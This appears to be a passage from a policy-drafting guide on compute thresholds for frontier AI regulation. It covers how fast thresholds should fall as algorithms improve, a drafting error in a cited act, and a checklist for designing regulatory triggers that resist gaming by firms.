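If the agency takes no action, the compute threshold falls to 10^24 operations in 2031. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that took 10^25 operations in January 2027 will by then take about 1.6 × 10^23. The formula would therefore lower the threshold too slowly, and the agency would need the spending test and clause 1A to cover the difference. A formula that lowered it faster would bring in many small developers if progress slowed.

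The July FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years but lets officials only raise the thresholds, even though they must consider improvements in algorithms, which usually justify a lower compute threshold. The act also contains a faulty cross-reference, an error drafters should check for in any text. The provision that lets officials raise the compute threshold cites "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered and there is no subsection (l). A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but a company fighting an expensive duty might still base an argument on the error.

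### A checklist for any trigger

- What is the cheapest way for a firm to stay below the threshold without reducing the danger?
- How long after the danger rises does the measured quantity reach the threshold, and how much longer before anyone must act?
- Who takes the measurement, who pays them, and who can check it with a second source?
- What must the firm do while a result is missing, late or in dispute?
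- If the trigger acts by mistake, how much harm does it do, and how quickly can someone undo it?
- If the provision combines several measures, would the same trick or error defeat all of them?
- If nobody changes the number for five years, which firms will it wrongly cover or miss?
- What ends the duty, and could a firm get there by repeating a test until it is lucky?
- On what date does the provision act if the trigger never does?
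- Which past accidents would it have missed?
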